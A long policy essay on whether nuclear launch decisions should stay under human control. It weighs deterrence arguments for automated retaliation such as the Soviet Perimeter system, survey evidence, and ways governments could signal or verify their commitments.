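*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants imagined that a nuclear strike on an Iranian city could end a ground war and save American troops. Support was 31.6% in the group told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6% in a separate group told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike seemed acceptable by comparison.

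The experiment gives advocates a good reason to worry about AI that prepares a leader's options, since the list of options can change the decision even if every fact on it is accurate. It gives much less support to the view that requiring a human decision is enough. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses, and a rule that only people may decide would not provide that protection.

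Opinion polls show wide support for human control, though the questions are about lethal force in general, and a nuclear launch is a different decision. Morning Consult's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 79% of American adults, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In the same poll, 75% said that AI was "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Because this objection is to AI's current reliability, it could fade as the technology improves.

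ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 2,200 American adults for an advocacy group, shows how much people's answers depend on wording. It asked whether "decisions about using lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, and 75% agreed. It also asked whether AI weapons "should ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill someone in war, with no human making the final decision. Only 57% disagreed, and 29% agreed. Since 75% and 29% add up to 104%, at least 4% of the sample agreed with both statements.

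Support for restraint is also weaker when people think about rivals. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported on a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if other countries developed such weapons first. A government that wanted to automate part of its nuclear forces could therefore win the public over by saying that an enemy had already done so.

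## The deterrence case for automatic retaliation

A government that wanted to automate its nuclear retaliation could argue that automation makes war less likely. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, and the enemy has to believe that someone will be able and willing to carry out the threat. A surprise attack on the country's leaders might leave nobody able to give the order, or leave a survivor who saw no point in killing millions of foreigners after losing his own country. A machine that could launch without a human order would solve both problems.

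### Leaders who fear dying first

Strategists use "decapitation" to mean an attack intended to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. The danger is greatest where very few people can order a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter from around 2000 on Soviet and Russian forces, describes Soviet decision-making as so centralised that losing the top leadership and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation.

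A leader who fears being killed before he can order retaliation could plan to launch as soon as his satellites and radars reported an attack, but he might then start a war over a false alarm. He could instead give officers permission to launch without him, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances, according to the 2025 version of Schwartz and Horowitz's paper. But an officer might misuse that permission. In theory, an automatic system avoids both risks. If the leader is sure that retaliation will follow his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is true.

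Two veterans of the Soviet programme said that Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, was meant to restrain people who might launch too soon. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes one of them, Zheleznyakov, as saying it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". If they were right, a machine that acts only after bombs have exploded could prevent a war that a hasty person would have started. Banning such machines might push a frightened government towards launching on warning of an attack, which the norm allows if people check the warning and give the order.

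### Why a leader might tie his own hands

Once a nuclear attack has happened, deterrence has failed. Retaliation would not save anyone, and it might provoke the enemy into firing its remaining weapons. An attacker who expected a surviving leader to reason this way might think it could get away with a first strike. So before any attack, the leader would be safer giving up the power to hold back, provided the enemy knew about it.

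The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic version of this argument, which is often illustrated with the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling also imagined two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other will not believe him, but if he moves closer to the edge, he makes an accident more likely, and the other may give in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

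A computer can carry out a threat that no sane person would. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), says that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Automatic retaliation could also add credibility to promises to protect allies, which are harder to believe than threats of self-defence. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

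The analogy also shows the argument's weaknesses. Throwing away a steering wheel does nothing if the other driver does not see it, and if both drivers do it, they crash. Besides, deterrence can work without certain retaliation. A single surviving submarine could destroy many of an attacker's cities, so the attacker would have to be nearly sure that nobody would strike back. Automation therefore adds most to deterrence for a state with few weapons that could survive an attack, and much less for the United States.

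### Perimeter

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the only system close to automatic retaliation that a state is known to have deployed. It went on combat duty in 1985, and West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic". *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) introduced it to a wide audience. The magazine article was based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped perfect the system.

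According to the book chapter, Soviet and Russian forces can launch without a direct order from the supreme commander only if three conditions hold:

1. The supreme commander has given permission in advance, probably early in the conflict.
2. The command equipment confirms that it has lost contact with him.
3. Sensors that pick up seismic shocks and other effects register nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

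The central command centre or a reserve one can then order a launch using its own codes. Perimeter is a backup way of delivering that order, using rockets that fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too.

The system therefore seems to keep one human decision, made in a command bunker, and remove the later ones. American missile crews can refuse to turn their keys, but a Russian crew could not refuse if its missiles received the signal directly.

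Soviet designers originally planned to remove the decision in the bunker as well. The leader would have switched the system on at the first signs of an attack. If it then received no order to stop within a set time, the rockets would have launched automatically. The Soviet authorities rejected this plan partly because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun. According to the chapter, "by all indications" they never deployed the automatic version.

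The evidence for that conclusion is thin. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no information about Russian nuclear command, and the description draws on a few publications, some of them by Yarynich. Other accounts make Perimeter sound more automatic. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that it would launch missiles automatically. RAND, an American research organisation, calls it an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. It lists a false signal in the system as one of three ways an accidental nuclear conflict could begin. RAND's description is compatible with a duty officer in a bunker giving the order, since that officer is not a national leader.

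It is unclear how much that officer would control. He might know that the ground had shaken and that contact with Moscow had been lost, but not who had attacked or whether the explosion was an accident. He would also have a checklist, and Thompson points out that soldiers learn to follow them. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Supporters of the norm want to preserve that hesitation, while someone who accepts the commitment argument would want to remove it because an enemy might count on it.

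The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, so the system could hardly have frightened the United States in the way Schelling's argument requires. Experts wrote about it from the early 1990s, but in 2009 it still seemed to surprise James Woolsey, a former CIA director. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action*, he told Thompson, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The secrecy fits the veterans' explanation better, since a system meant to calm Soviet leaders could do so without Americans knowing about it.

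Russia apparently still has Perimeter. In an interview reported in November 2018, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that the system had been modernised, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized*. Two years later Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today". Neither man said whether an officer must still order the launch, and Russia's 2026 statement about human judgment does not settle the question.

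### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need its own automatic retaliation system. Their argument starts from the shrinking time to decide on a response. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might give no warning.

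Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives to automatic retaliation. The United States could build forces that could survive a first strike and respond, for example by moving missiles around by road and rail, though this would mean accepting many American deaths. It could attack first if intelligence showed an enemy preparing to strike. Or it could station missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate.

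Their fourth option is an AI command system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They note that this would go well beyond Perimeter because "the system itself would determine the response".

The proposed system would also act earlier than Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership. It would assess an attack while the missiles were still in the air and the president might be alive, so a false warning could set it off. The best argument for Perimeter is that automation lets leaders wait, and that argument does not support a system built to act sooner.

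The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, conceded that AI is "no panacea", and said that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, not which option Washington chose. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a news report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described their solution as giving AI control over the launch button, which is a fair description of the fourth option. Lowther and McGiffin still supported the idea in March 2024, when War on the Rocks, which had published the original article, published their sequel, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

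In the fullest reply, *Whither Skynet*, O'Brien (2019) disputes the premise, arguing that Russia's new weapons change much less than Lowther and McGiffin think. A hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower on a long flight, so the president would have more time. The Poseidon underwater drone cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades, and the United States responded by spreading its leaders among several places.

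O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the confusion of a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, and he replied that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. Part of this objection is weaker now, because AI systems have become far better at reasoning from incomplete and contradictory information since 2019. But reasoning cannot recover data from a satellite that the enemy has destroyed, and an enemy that knew how the system worked could feed it false signals. People would have the same difficulty, as O'Brien admits, but they would not be bound to launch.

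His most persuasive point is that there are cheaper remedies. The United States could use more mobile command posts, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that it could stay airborne longer, or give submarine commanders sealed letters of last resort, as Britain does. Each of these would make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, while leaving the launch decision to a person. Most scholars who favour more AI in nuclear forces also do not endorse automatic launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, wrote in 2021 that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making".

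A poorer state may be unable to afford these remedies. North Korea has no large fleet of quiet missile submarines, and its enemies have discussed killing its leaders. The deterrence case is therefore stronger for states like North Korea, which rarely explain their nuclear plans, and weakest for the country where people have argued for it most openly.

### Whether automated threats are more believable

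Nobody has made a public nuclear threat backed by an automatic launcher, so there is no historical evidence of whether one would work. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

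In the first survey, half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would make it, and that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group also read that the automatic system was switched on.

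The second survey weakened the contrast by leaving out the sentences about who would make the final decision. A third survey used the same wording with Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each considered both versions, in random order.

| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to use missiles or aircraft anyway | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
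|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference (about 39% either way) | Support about 9 points lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

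The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought Russia about equally likely to attack in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The surveys did not test either explanation.

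The effects are modest. A change of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and in the first survey, 42% to 47% of the public still supported crossing Putin's line. An earlier comparison suggests that a leader could get much of the benefit without automating the threat. All participants first considered a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, MPs' resistance to crossing the line rose by 0.39 when Putin made an explicit nuclear threat under his own control, and by another 0.18 when he automated it. Automation accounted for more of the difference in a simpler count of who supported crossing the line.

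The surveys probably show automation at its most persuasive, because participants were told as fact that the system existed and was on, whereas a real government would have to prove it. Answering a questionnaire is also very different from deciding whether to fight Russia.

More importantly for the deterrence case, the experiments did not test whether automation prevents a first strike. In the scenario, Russia was the invader and used the threat to stop others from helping its victim. The results support the claim that giving up the option to hold back can make a nuclear threat more effective, but this is as useful for blackmail as for self-defence. A state that welcomed automatic retaliation as a stronger deterrent would have to expect rivals to use it to protect a conquest.

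### A calculation with illustrative figures

Whether automatic retaliation makes a country safer depends on how many attacks it prevents and how many wars it starts by mistake. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an enemy attack without automation, *b* the lower chance with it, and *m* the yearly chance of a mistaken launch that automation adds. If an enemy attack and a mistaken launch would each cause the same loss, *L*, the expected yearly loss is *a* × *L* without automation and (*b* + *m*) × *L* with it. Automation lowers the expected loss only if *a* − *b* is greater than *m*.

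Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year and automation halves it. Automation would then prevent an average of one attack every 2,000 years. If it caused mistaken launches more often than that, it would do more harm than good.

Now suppose the machine makes a mistake once in 3,000 years, which is good enough to pass that test, and the rival considers building one that is just as reliable. A mistake by either machine would mean war. The table gives the first country's yearly chance of nuclear war in each case:

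| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| First country keeps human control | 0.100% | 0.133% |
| First country automates | 0.083% | 0.117% |

The first country lowers its own risk by automating, whatever the rival does, and the rival has the same reason to automate. But if both automate, each ends up with a risk of 0.117%, up from 0.1%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. For both countries to be safer than before, each machine would have to make a mistake less than once in 4,000 years.

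This result assumes each government is sure it would never attack first, and so sees no benefit in the rival's deterrent. An outsider who thought either side might attack would also count the attacks the rival's machine prevented, and the limit would return to one mistake in 2,000 years. But governments tend to trust their own intentions, so the more pessimistic result is probably closer to how they would see it.

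The figures favor automation, since halving the chance of an attack is a lot to expect if the country already has submarines that can retaliate. If automation prevented only a tenth of attacks, mistaken launches would have to happen less than once in 10,000 years. The assumption that both kinds of war are equally bad also matters more once both sides have automated, because a human leader might hold back after a mistaken launch of a few missiles, while an automated system would retaliate.

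Nobody could show that a machine met such a limit. An automatic system that made a mistake once a century on average, twenty times the limit, would still have about a two-in-three chance of running without a mistake for 41 years, the time since Perimeter entered service. A system that waits for nuclear explosions and a break in communications might be reliable enough, because several things would have to go wrong together. One that acted on warnings almost certainly would not be, given that American command posts received four false warnings in the seven months from November 1979.

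### Whether anyone is tempted

The best reply to the deterrence case is that the calculation gives governments a reason to want a rule that also binds their rivals. But such a rule might not hold, because by the same calculation, a government that trusted its own machine enough would gain by breaking it.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch. They expect the temptation to be greatest for a state that fears decapitation or a very fast conventional defeat, or one that is losing a war and wants to gamble. They add that claims of automation may be more believable from autocrats known to distrust their armed forces. Such a ruler might prefer a machine to a general who could use launch authority against him. But he would also dislike giving up control, and an automatic launcher takes the decision away from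 him as well as his generals.

The history of Perimeter is the best evidence on this point. The Soviet Union feared decapitation, had the technology, and designed an automatic mode, but if the available accounts are right, it chose to keep an officer in the bunker. It made that choice before any campaign against such systems and without a disaster to prompt it, apparently out of prudence rather than shame. Supporters of the norm would therefore be asking Russia to keep to a choice Soviet officials had already made for their own purposes.

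A government may be more tempted to claim it has an automatic launcher than to build one. Bluffing could provide some of the deterrent benefit without the risk of a malfunction, and rivals would struggle to disprove the claim because no state would share its launch system's source code. But a bluff would still damage the norm, because a rival might believe it and build a real launcher in response.

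However, a threat works only if the other side knows about it, so a leader who wants to use automation for blackmail has to announce it. Other governments can then condemn him or impose sanctions, and Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that they promise in advance to do so. Stigma is much less useful against a system like Perimeter, which can reassure a country's own leaders even if it is kept secret.

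The public has so far shown little sign of finding an automated nuclear threat more shameful than an ordinary one. In the first British survey, automation did not significantly increase participants' sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending. Participants may already have been so alarmed by a nuclear threat that their answers had little room to rise. Still, the result does not suggest that a leader who automated his forces would face a large extra penalty.

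In a crisis, stigma would probably not outweigh the temptation to automate retaliation. A leader who expects to die within hours will not care much about condemnation at the United Nations, and sanctions and rearmament by his enemies take months or years to hurt him. The norm might even help him, because the horror it creates around automatic launch would make his threat more frightening.

Stigma is more likely to work in peacetime, when a government decides whether to build the system, and leaders can't switch on a system in a crisis if it was never built. To build it, engineers have to connect sensors to launch equipment, protect the codes and test everything, and the government has to find the money and persuade its officers to cooperate. AI can speed up the programming, but not all of this work. In peacetime, leaders also still have to think about allies, budgets and reputation, and objections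 from their own officers can make a difference.

Even then, a government that sincerely fears decapitation will weigh disapproval against survival. Other states can do more by reducing that fear. Lowther and McGiffin say that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. A similar assurance today would be hard to trust, but unlike a promise of human control, it would address the reason for building an automatic launcher. Survivable forces also help, because a leader who knows that his submarines will survive an attack has much less need for automatic retaliation.

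## How anyone could tell whether the norm binds

A government would decide in secret whether to build an automatic launcher, so for years its public promise of human control might be the only evidence other countries have. To judge whether the norm binds, they need some way to tell a government that feels bound by its promise from one that merely finds it convenient.

### Whether the promises cost anything

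Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can enforce. If a government that plans to automate its nuclear forces would make the same promise as one that does not, a listener learns nothing from the promise. That may be the case here, because authoritarian leaders, according to AI Frontiers, are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has operational authority to order a launch, so when he endorsed human control he was endorsing his own power.

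MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take a similar view of the Lima statement in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, though they mean it as praise. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". On this account, the United States and China have matching policies that each adopted for its own reasons. A norm also requires each side to think the other would be wrong to change its policy.

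China did not make the promise easily. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported, two months before the Lima meeting, that the White House had disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the sentence took a year of hard diplomacy. This difficulty suggests that China saw a drawback to making the promise, probably that it would appear to negotiate about nuclear weapons at American request. China's willingness to accept that drawback is only weak evidence that it would keep the promise once it wanted an automatic launcher.

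A government's promise never to automate its launch decision is informative only if insincere governments are less likely to make it, and they can easily give a speech. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer is already 90% sure a government will never automate the decision. If every government would make the promise, sincere or not, the observer is still 90% sure after hearing it. If all sincere governments but only half of insincere ones would make it, the figure rises to about 95%. If the government lets outside auditors into its command centres, which 60% of sincere governments would do but only 6% of insincere ones, the observer can be about 99% sure.

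Supporters of the declarations can accept all this and still defend making them early. Imagine that in 2035 a president who fears a surprise attack asks for an automatic launcher. In a country that has never promised anything, this is an ordinary military purchase, but after a declaration, officers who dislike the idea can point to published policy, legislators can ask why it changed, and allies can ask whether the government misled them. The president can overrule them, but only by announcing a reversal or by keeping a secret from many people who would object. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers by backing out of a public commitment. It is much lower where nobody can safely question the leader, so this argument is stronger for the United States, Britain, France and India than for China, Russia or North Korea.

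Timing also helps. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people overstate how hard it is to regulate a technology that moves as fast as AI. The speed that matters for nuclear risk is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and they absorb it slowly. A rule that exists before engineers write the requirements for a new command system can influence those requirements, whereas a later rule would mean replacing equipment.

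The cheap-talk objection is right that we can learn little from the promises today. The reply is a prediction about their later effects, which nobody can test fully until some government wants to break its word. There are smaller signs to look for before then.

### Signs that a government feels bound

| Sign | What outsiders could see | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successors repeat the promise | Nearly everything, since repetition is public | The Trump administration renewed the American promise, in slightly looser words |
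| The promise enters doctrine and law | Published texts, but not secret orders | Section 1638 in the United States, and a general passage in China's 2025 white paper |
| Armed forces change what they buy | Something in the United States, very little in Russia, China or North Korea | No publicly known case |
| A government offers excuses for an apparent breach | The excuse, if anyone discovers the breach | No test yet |
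| Other governments condemn a breach | Public protests, but not private ones | No clear case |

The easiest sign to observe is whether governments keep repeating their commitment, though this is also among the easiest to fake. Repetition is still better evidence than a promise that a government has never withdrawn, because a norm can fade without anyone deciding to abandon it. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon body, notes that the Trump administration has not rescinded Biden's 2023 declaration on military AI but appears to pay it little attention.

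Changes in procurement would be the most convincing sign that the norm binds, because they cost money. A military that took the norm seriously might require a new warning system to wait for a person, or pay for a second command post to reduce its need for an automatic launcher. Some of this would show up in American budgets and congressional hearings. But a missing budget line proves little, since every nuclear-armed state has secret programmes, and a government that never wanted the launcher would not buy one anyway. A project that officials cancelled or redesigned because of the norm, after starting it, would be much better evidence.

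Excuses are evidence of which rules a government thinks it has to answer to. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it seems to break it but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within that rule. Suppose a defector revealed that Russia could launch missiles with no officer involved. If Moscow replied that an officer always approves the launch, that would suggest the norm had some influence, even if the reply was a lie. There would be serious reason to doubt that the norm binds if Moscow instead said that how it launches its missiles is nobody else's business.

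Governments can condemn a policy before any state has broken the norm. North Korea's law on automatic nuclear strikes has been public since 2022. The seven governments that support human control could ask whether a person would order such a strike, and object if not. They have condemned North Korea's weapons many times, but there is no well-known case of their using this principle against the law. This is discouraging, because they risk almost nothing by criticising North Korea.

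### Why inspectors could not settle the question

Traditional arms control deals mostly with large objects. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads. An automatic launch function, however, might be a small part of a program on a computer that looks like every other computer in the bunker.

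Even an inspector who read all the code could not be sure that the same program was running the next day. Cryptography helps a little, because the inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and check it again later. The fingerprint is a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. But it would have to come from the machine that controls the missiles, and the inspector would have to know that no other machine could launch them.

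Part of the difficulty is that outsiders cannot easily tell military AI software from civilian software, or a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem" in his response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution paper by members of an American–Chinese expert dialogue.

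Kahl also warns that the openness needed to check an agreement may expose real weaknesses. To prove that a person controls its launches, a state might have to show where that person sits, how the order travels and how long each step takes. An enemy could use this information to plan a strike that kills the leadership before it can respond. Verification is therefore hardest in the states where it matters most, because a government that fears such a strike has the strongest reasons both to automate and to keep inspectors out.

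Access alone would not solve the problem either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and favours limits that states impose on themselves. An inspector could confirm that a launch needs an officer's approval without learning whether the officer would ever refuse. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese expert who also responded to Sisson, argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the person's role amounts to giving formal approval.

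Some Americans doubt that China would obey any rule on AI. NIPP (2026), a hawkish think tank in Virginia, predicts that the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China followed such rules, and compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. It argues that China is behind in important areas of AI and would gain by slowing everyone else down. That is a reason to be suspicious of limits on AI development, but a much weaker reason to be suspicious of a norm on launch decisions, because an American president who keeps the launch decision does not slow American AI at all.

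Breaches can also become known without inspectors. The outside world learned about Perimeter largely from people who had worked on it, though only years after it entered service. A government considering building a secret launcher would have some reason to worry that leaks, foreign spies or officers who later gave interviews might expose it, though that risk does not amount to verification.

### Steps a government could take alone

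Since governments cannot easily inspect one another, many proposals would have each one examine itself. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive check of a country's nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), points out that a government can carry one out without negotiating with anyone. Congress required an independent American review in 2022. The reviewers finished it in 2024 and briefed Congress. NTI has since held workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, according to its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

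A fail-safe review could find that a warning program had gained an unintended route to the launch system, which no diplomat would discover. But other countries would learn only that a review had taken place, unless the government published something about it. These reviews also look for launches that the leadership did not want, so an automatic launcher that the leadership had deliberately ordered could pass. Reviewers would have to ask separately whether any system can launch without a new human order. A government could publish the answer without describing the system.

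Kimball proposes keeping early-warning AI physically separate from launch equipment. An inspector could check the wiring of a particular room without reading any code, although another connection might exist elsewhere. Separation also cannot stop an officer from trusting the AI's conclusion and typing it into the launch equipment. Malware can sometimes cross the gap too. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection.

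Kimball warns that the Pentagon intends to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, so badly configured conventional software could contribute to an accidental nuclear launch. Sun doubts that the two can be fully separated, because the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both. AI tools could still be kept separate from launch equipment, but this overlap makes the separation harder to define. Outsiders could watch whether the Pentagon builds a separate system for launch orders while merging the rest, since doing so would mean giving up some convenience for the sake of the norm.

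An easier step would be for governments to publish doctrine that lists the actions they consider critical to a nuclear decision and states who checks the machine's work at each one. This would not show what happens in practice, but it would give a country's own officers a standard to follow. Other governments could also compare the text with the next version, which is hard to do with a phrase as short as "human control".

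National legislation can go further because legislatures control spending. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, treats such laws as a way to build confidence abroad, and discusses a bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Section 1638, which Congress did enact, is a statement of policy and doesn't ban spending. Under a ban, officials who wanted such a system would have to hide it from Congress as well as from other countries. Other countries would learn much less from a similar law in China or Russia, because the leader it was supposed to restrain has little to fear from the legislature.

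AI companies might notice some breaches first. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026) sets out seven principles, one of which is that AI developers must contribute to "anticipatory risk governance". A developer whose contract forbade the use of its models in launch systems would know if the armed forces asked to remove the clause. But it might not know how they used a model on a classified network, and a government could build a crude automatic launcher without help from an AI company.

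Allowing more time for a launch decision would leave more physical evidence than most of these steps. A government could give up plans to launch before enemy warheads land, keep fewer missiles ready to fire, or store some warheads away from their missiles. Satellites and spies could detect some of these changes, but the government could reverse many of them in a crisis. The changes also wouldn't prove that a person makes the launch decision, because the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system was also designed to wait.

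### Steps that need other governments

Regular reports would make gradual changes easier to see. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reporting and independent audits alongside a binding commitment. If governments answered the same questions every year for a body of experts, anyone could notice when an answer became vaguer or disappeared. The experts could not tell whether the answers were true. Auditors with security clearances could, but foreign governments would have to trust auditors who worked for a rival.

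Kahl suggests that countries exchange their principles and procedures for testing military AI, but not the code. A country could then show that it tests how well its officers catch a machine's errors, while keeping the results secret. This seems somewhat more practical given Perry World House's point that much military AI comes from private companies, whose testing standards are already partly public. Governments could refer to those standards in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme.

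A less intrusive exchange would cover each side's fears about AI rather than its systems. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested before the Beijing summit that the two presidents share their views of AI's escalation risks. An American official could say which Chinese uses of AI would alarm Washington most without revealing anything about American systems. Such an exchange would not show whether either side was complying, but each might learn which of its own projects the other would regard as a breach.

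The most developed joint measure so far is the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that American officials proposed it to China's vice premier shortly before the summit. She classes the channel and the dialogue as voluntary confidence-building measures and notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. A Cold War precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems.

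A hotline cannot show who controls the missiles, but a government could use it to give its first explanation of an apparent breach. Whether it works will depend on practical details. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from American and Chinese talks on military safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the 2024 AI talks in Geneva did not go well partly because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Kahl adds that AI can now imitate a voice. He wants each side to promise never to fake the other's messages, and both to agree on ways to check that a call is real.

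A promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's command systems with AI would be easier to monitor than most. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, presents proposals from one American and one Chinese author. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, these include a red line around nuclear systems, human control of any cyberattack with serious consequences, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Kahl similarly wants a pledge added to the Lima statement that neither side will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command.

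A state whose nuclear command network was interfered with by another state's AI system might detect the intrusion and would have every reason to complain, whereas a launcher that a state builds for itself has no such victim. But it would be hard to work out who was responsible. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the experts fear that such interference could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The system might also have acted without its owner's orders. An accused government would have to deny responsibility quickly and have some chance of being believed, so the promise not to interfere and the hotline depend on each other. Even so, a state could keep this promise and still automate its own retaliation.

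A treaty would be the strongest formal commitment. It could define human control, cover systems that a leader switches on in advance and give other states legal grounds to complain about a breach. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally renounced them. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for Trump and Xi to extend the principle to other nuclear powers and have officials work out its implementation and verification. Tsinghua CISS also favours bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and taking the issue to the United Nations.

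In the United States, a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, governments increasingly prefer non-binding measures because treaties are difficult to make and keep, and in the United States such measures do not need congressional approval. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the American–Chinese AI talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They may be right that technical experts would talk more freely that way, but officials who avoid the subject of norms are unlikely to ask each other what human control means.

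A treaty would also have all the verification problems of a declaration. A government could accuse a rival of cheating, and the rival might have no safe way to prove its innocence. If the Senate then rejected the treaty, the norm could end up weaker than before. A short political agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states seems a better next step. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) framework for nuclear AI includes a high-level political declaration and voluntary national measures.

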